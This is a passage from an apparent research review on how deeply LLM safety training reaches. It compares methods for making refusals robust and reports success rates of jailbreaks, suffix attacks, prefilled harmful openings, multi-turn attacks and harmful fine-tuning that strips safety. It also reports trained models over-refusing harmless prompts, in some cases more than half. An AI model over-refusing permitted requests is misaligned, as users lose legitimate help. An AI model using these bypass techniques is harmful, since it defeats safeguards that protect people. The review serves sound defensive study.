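| | Preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

After imitation training, Llama refused most of the harmless prompts and still answered almost half of the reworded harmful ones. A model can therefore refuse much more often without its refusal basin fitting harmful requests any better.

Adding reasoning helped a lot on StrongREJECT, at least for Llama and Gemma, but hardly at all on WildJailbreak. Both sets test something like robustness to rewording, yet they would lead to opposite conclusions about whether reasoning improves it. The StrongREJECT forms come from a few fixed templates, which may be easier to recognise than WildJailbreak's more varied disguises.

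Preference training had the lowest rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak for every model, but it used different training data from the other two methods. Those methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Preference training needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts. If that set kept all 4,000 safety prompts, they made up at least 36 percent of it, compared with 20 percent for the other methods. A larger share of safety prompts could explain part of preference training's advantage.

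The over-refusal column also depends on a list of phrases to detect refusals. A model that learned to reason first may word its refusals differently, so Gemma's 0.8 percent could be too low. The results were also not perfectly repeatable, since 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched between refusal and compliance across two runs of the same preference-trained Gemma model under matched conditions.

### Did the methods change refusal inside the model?

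Nguyen and colleagues estimated a refusal direction for each trained model. In all three model families, the directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle-to-late layers after imitation or preference training, but grew gradually through the network after reasoning training.

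To find the components that carry refusal, they also replaced one component's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one, and measured how far the model's preference moved from refusal towards compliance. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after imitation training. After reasoning training, the largest effect came from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After preference training, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks.

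Gemma gives the clearest test of whether spreading refusal over many components protects it from rewording. Nguyen and colleagues found that all the components they examined had effects of similar size, both in the model trained by imitation and in the one trained on preferences. Yet the imitation-trained model gave harmful answers to 44.2 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 3.4 percent for the preference-trained model. Spreading refusal over many components was evidently not enough to make it robust across prompts.

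From these experiments, Nguyen and colleagues derive an "alignment trilemma" between three goals: spreading refusal over many components so that no single one is a weak point, strengthening safety without losing general ability, and correcting a model's safety behaviour through small, local edits. They report that no method achieved all three and that improving one made another worse.

Part of this trade-off follows almost from the definitions. If many components contribute equally to refusal, editing one of them will do little, which is how Nguyen and colleagues explain why editing a single attention head failed in Gemma. If a developer can correct a refusal with one small edit, an attacker who has the weights can disable it the same way.

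The remaining condition, safety without loss of ability, seems to depend more on the model family than on the training method. Adding the refusal direction to Llama's activations made its score on 200 knowledge questions collapse after all three kinds of training. After imitation, for example, the score fell from 35.5 percent to 16.5 percent and then to zero as the strength of the addition increased. Gemma's score stayed nearly constant after all three. All nine trained models fail at least one condition, but this is also thin evidence that the conditions conflict in general, since a tenth model might meet them all.

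Ability differed between the training methods before any steering. Llama scored 35.5 percent after imitation, 31.5 after reasoning and 28.5 after preference training, where guessing on the four-choice questions would give 25. In the steering tests, Gemma scored 53 to 55 percent after imitation, 40 to 44 after reasoning and 45 to 47 after preference training. With only 200 questions, the differences for Llama could be chance, but those for Gemma are probably real. The study did not measure response depth by supplying harmful openings for the models' responses.

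### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues, who first argued that safety training is only a few tokens deep, also tried to deepen it. They built 256 training examples, each combining a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the cases, the model learned to refuse immediately. In the other half, it learned to break off and refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer.

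To protect general ability, the researchers mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers. With $k$ as the number of harmful tokens shown, training minimised

$$0.2\, E\big[-\ln p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\, E\big[-\ln p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is a harmless instruction and $y'$ its answer. The first term directly raises the chance that a model returns to refusal after a harmful start.

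Applying this method to Llama 2 7B, which already had safety training, increased its divergence from the base model at later tokens and made harmful answers much rarer.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 20 harmful tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
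| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The rows with supplied tokens show a large gain in response depth, though all the openings fell within the 100 tokens that training covered. The suffix rows show how much of that gain carried over to changes in the prompt. Suffixes are usually optimized only to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase, so a model that can return to refusing after such an opening should resist them.

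It did so only in part. On the HEx-PHI instructions, training eliminated more than nine-tenths of the successful attacks that used supplied openings, but only half of those that used suffixes. One likely reason is that the suffix stays in the prompt and keeps influencing the answer after the opening words, which fits Zhou and Wang's first-token experiments.

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The main experiments did not measure over-refusal or test ordinary paraphrases.

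Qi and colleagues found that the new model, with its deeper responses, lost less of its safety during further training on harmless data, but training on harmful data could still undo that safety.

They got better results against harmful retraining by protecting the first few tokens directly. Ordinary retraining pushes up the probability of each new token $y_t$. Their method multiplies that push by

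$$2\,\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \ln p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \ln p_\theta(y_t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and both probabilities take the preceding text into account. The push weakens as the new model comes to favour a token more than the original did. At the second to fifth tokens, they set $\beta_t = 2$, so by the time a token has become ten times as probable as it was originally, the push is down to 2 percent of its normal strength. From the sixth token on, $\beta_t = 0.1$, and the push would still be at 89 percent.

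After ordinary retraining on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 88.9 percent of instructions, compared with 4.6 percent when the first tokens were protected during retraining. Models retrained on useful tasks with this protection did about as well on most tasks as those retrained without it, though Llama's score on arithmetic problems was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7 percent.

This is good causal evidence for how much depends on the opening tokens, since training barely constrained the later ones. A company that offers retraining as a service could impose the method on its customers, but the method doesn't make the weights themselves robust, because someone who has them could retrain without it.

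### From easy examples to hard ones

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav changed the order of existing preference-training data rather than adding new data such as recovery examples. They had the model answer each prompt and compared its answer with that prompt's pair of safe and unsafe examples. They counted a pair as easy if the model's answer was already closer to the safe example.

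The researchers trained the model in three stages, from the easiest third of the data to the hardest, and gradually added harder pairs within each stage. Preference training of this kind also limits how far a model drifts from a fixed reference copy. After each stage, they replaced that copy with the current model.

They began with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other developers had removed the safety guardrails, and compared their method with standard preference training on the same data. To measure depth, they used unsafe answers and calculated how much training had suppressed each token:

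$$\delta_t = \ln p_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppression averaged 3.3 over tokens 20 to 100 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. A suppression of 3.3 means a typical token is about 27 times less probable than before safety training, and 9.0 means it is about 8,100 times less probable.

The effect of training therefore reached further into the answer, but this number overstates the change in behaviour. Preference training makes rejected answers less probable, and the tested answers were rejected answers from the same data. A model can avoid the exact words of one unsafe answer and still write another. Replacing the reference copy also resets the limit on how far the model can drift, so some of the extra suppression may have occurred because the model moved further from its starting point.

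Supplying the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer tests the models' behaviour directly. Averaged over the three models, the rate of harmful answers fell from 45 percent with standard training to 23 percent with staged training. Llama improved the least, from 41.6 to 29.1 percent. Its rate with staged training is still far above the 3.4 percent Qi and colleagues measured with the same number of supplied tokens, although they used a different model, judge and set of answers.

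Kumar and colleagues also measured robustness to changed prompts. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, the share of harmful answers fell from 23.5 to 9.9 percent. Across five kinds of attack, including the supplied openings, the success rate fell from 37.4 to 20.9 percent.

In one of those attacks, PAIR, an attacking model rewrites the request up to ten times in light of earlier refusals, much as a persistent user does. Staged training helped Llama least against this attack, and the difference from standard training was within one standard deviation. PAIR covered only 40 requests, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, Llama's resistance to this kind of rewording had not clearly improved, even though its suppression deep in the answer had roughly tripled.

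The side effects were small. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed between 0 and 1.1 percent. The method may help safety-trained models less. When the researchers applied it to the normal releases of the same three models, which already seldom gave harmful answers, safety stayed the same or improved slightly.

### Moving the decision into an assessment

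A developer can choose where to concentrate safety instead of spreading it through the answer. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma and colleagues had a model write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. They trained the model on conversations that spread a harmful request over several messages, mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations.

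Every conversation came from a request known to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule could check whether the model should have refused, without a judge. The reward depended only on the last turn, where the harmful request becomes complete.

The table compares each unmodified model with its trained version. The safe rate is an average over five sets of multi-turn conversations. The table also gives a separate rate for the last set, which people wrote by hand.

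| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen3 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies, written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Harmless XSB prompts refused | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

These tests cover a kind of rewording that single-prompt tests miss, since each message can look harmless alone. But the conversations were scripted in advance, so no attacker adapted to the model's replies. The training also led to heavy over-refusal, with both trained models refusing more than half of the prompts in XSB, a second set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals.

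Average scores on six general tests barely changed. But the researchers ran these tests without the chat format, so the model never wrote an assessment, and the tests could hardly have detected a drop in performance from the new procedure. In multi-turn chat, the quality score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 out of 10 for Llama and rose from 6.08 to 7.36 for Qwen.

Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision to test whether it controls the reply. When they inserted "refuse", even a model with the instructions but no training gave a safe reply every time. When they inserted "comply", the untrained models usually gave harmful replies, while the trained ones remained much safer. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision. In a separate test, Llama trained without the decision line lost most of the protection, and it did worse than the unmodified model on the conversations written by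 people.

Ma and colleagues then measured response depth from the new starting point by inserting a decision to refuse, following it with the opening of a harmful reply, and letting the model continue. A few harmful tokens were enough to overcome the untrained models' refusal. The trained Llama resisted better, and its protection faded gradually as the opening grew longer. The trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained one, and the difference disappeared with longer openings. Yet Qwen had gained more than Llama on the multi-turn conversations, so its greater robustness to changed prompts did not depend on an ability to stop a harmful reply once it had begun.
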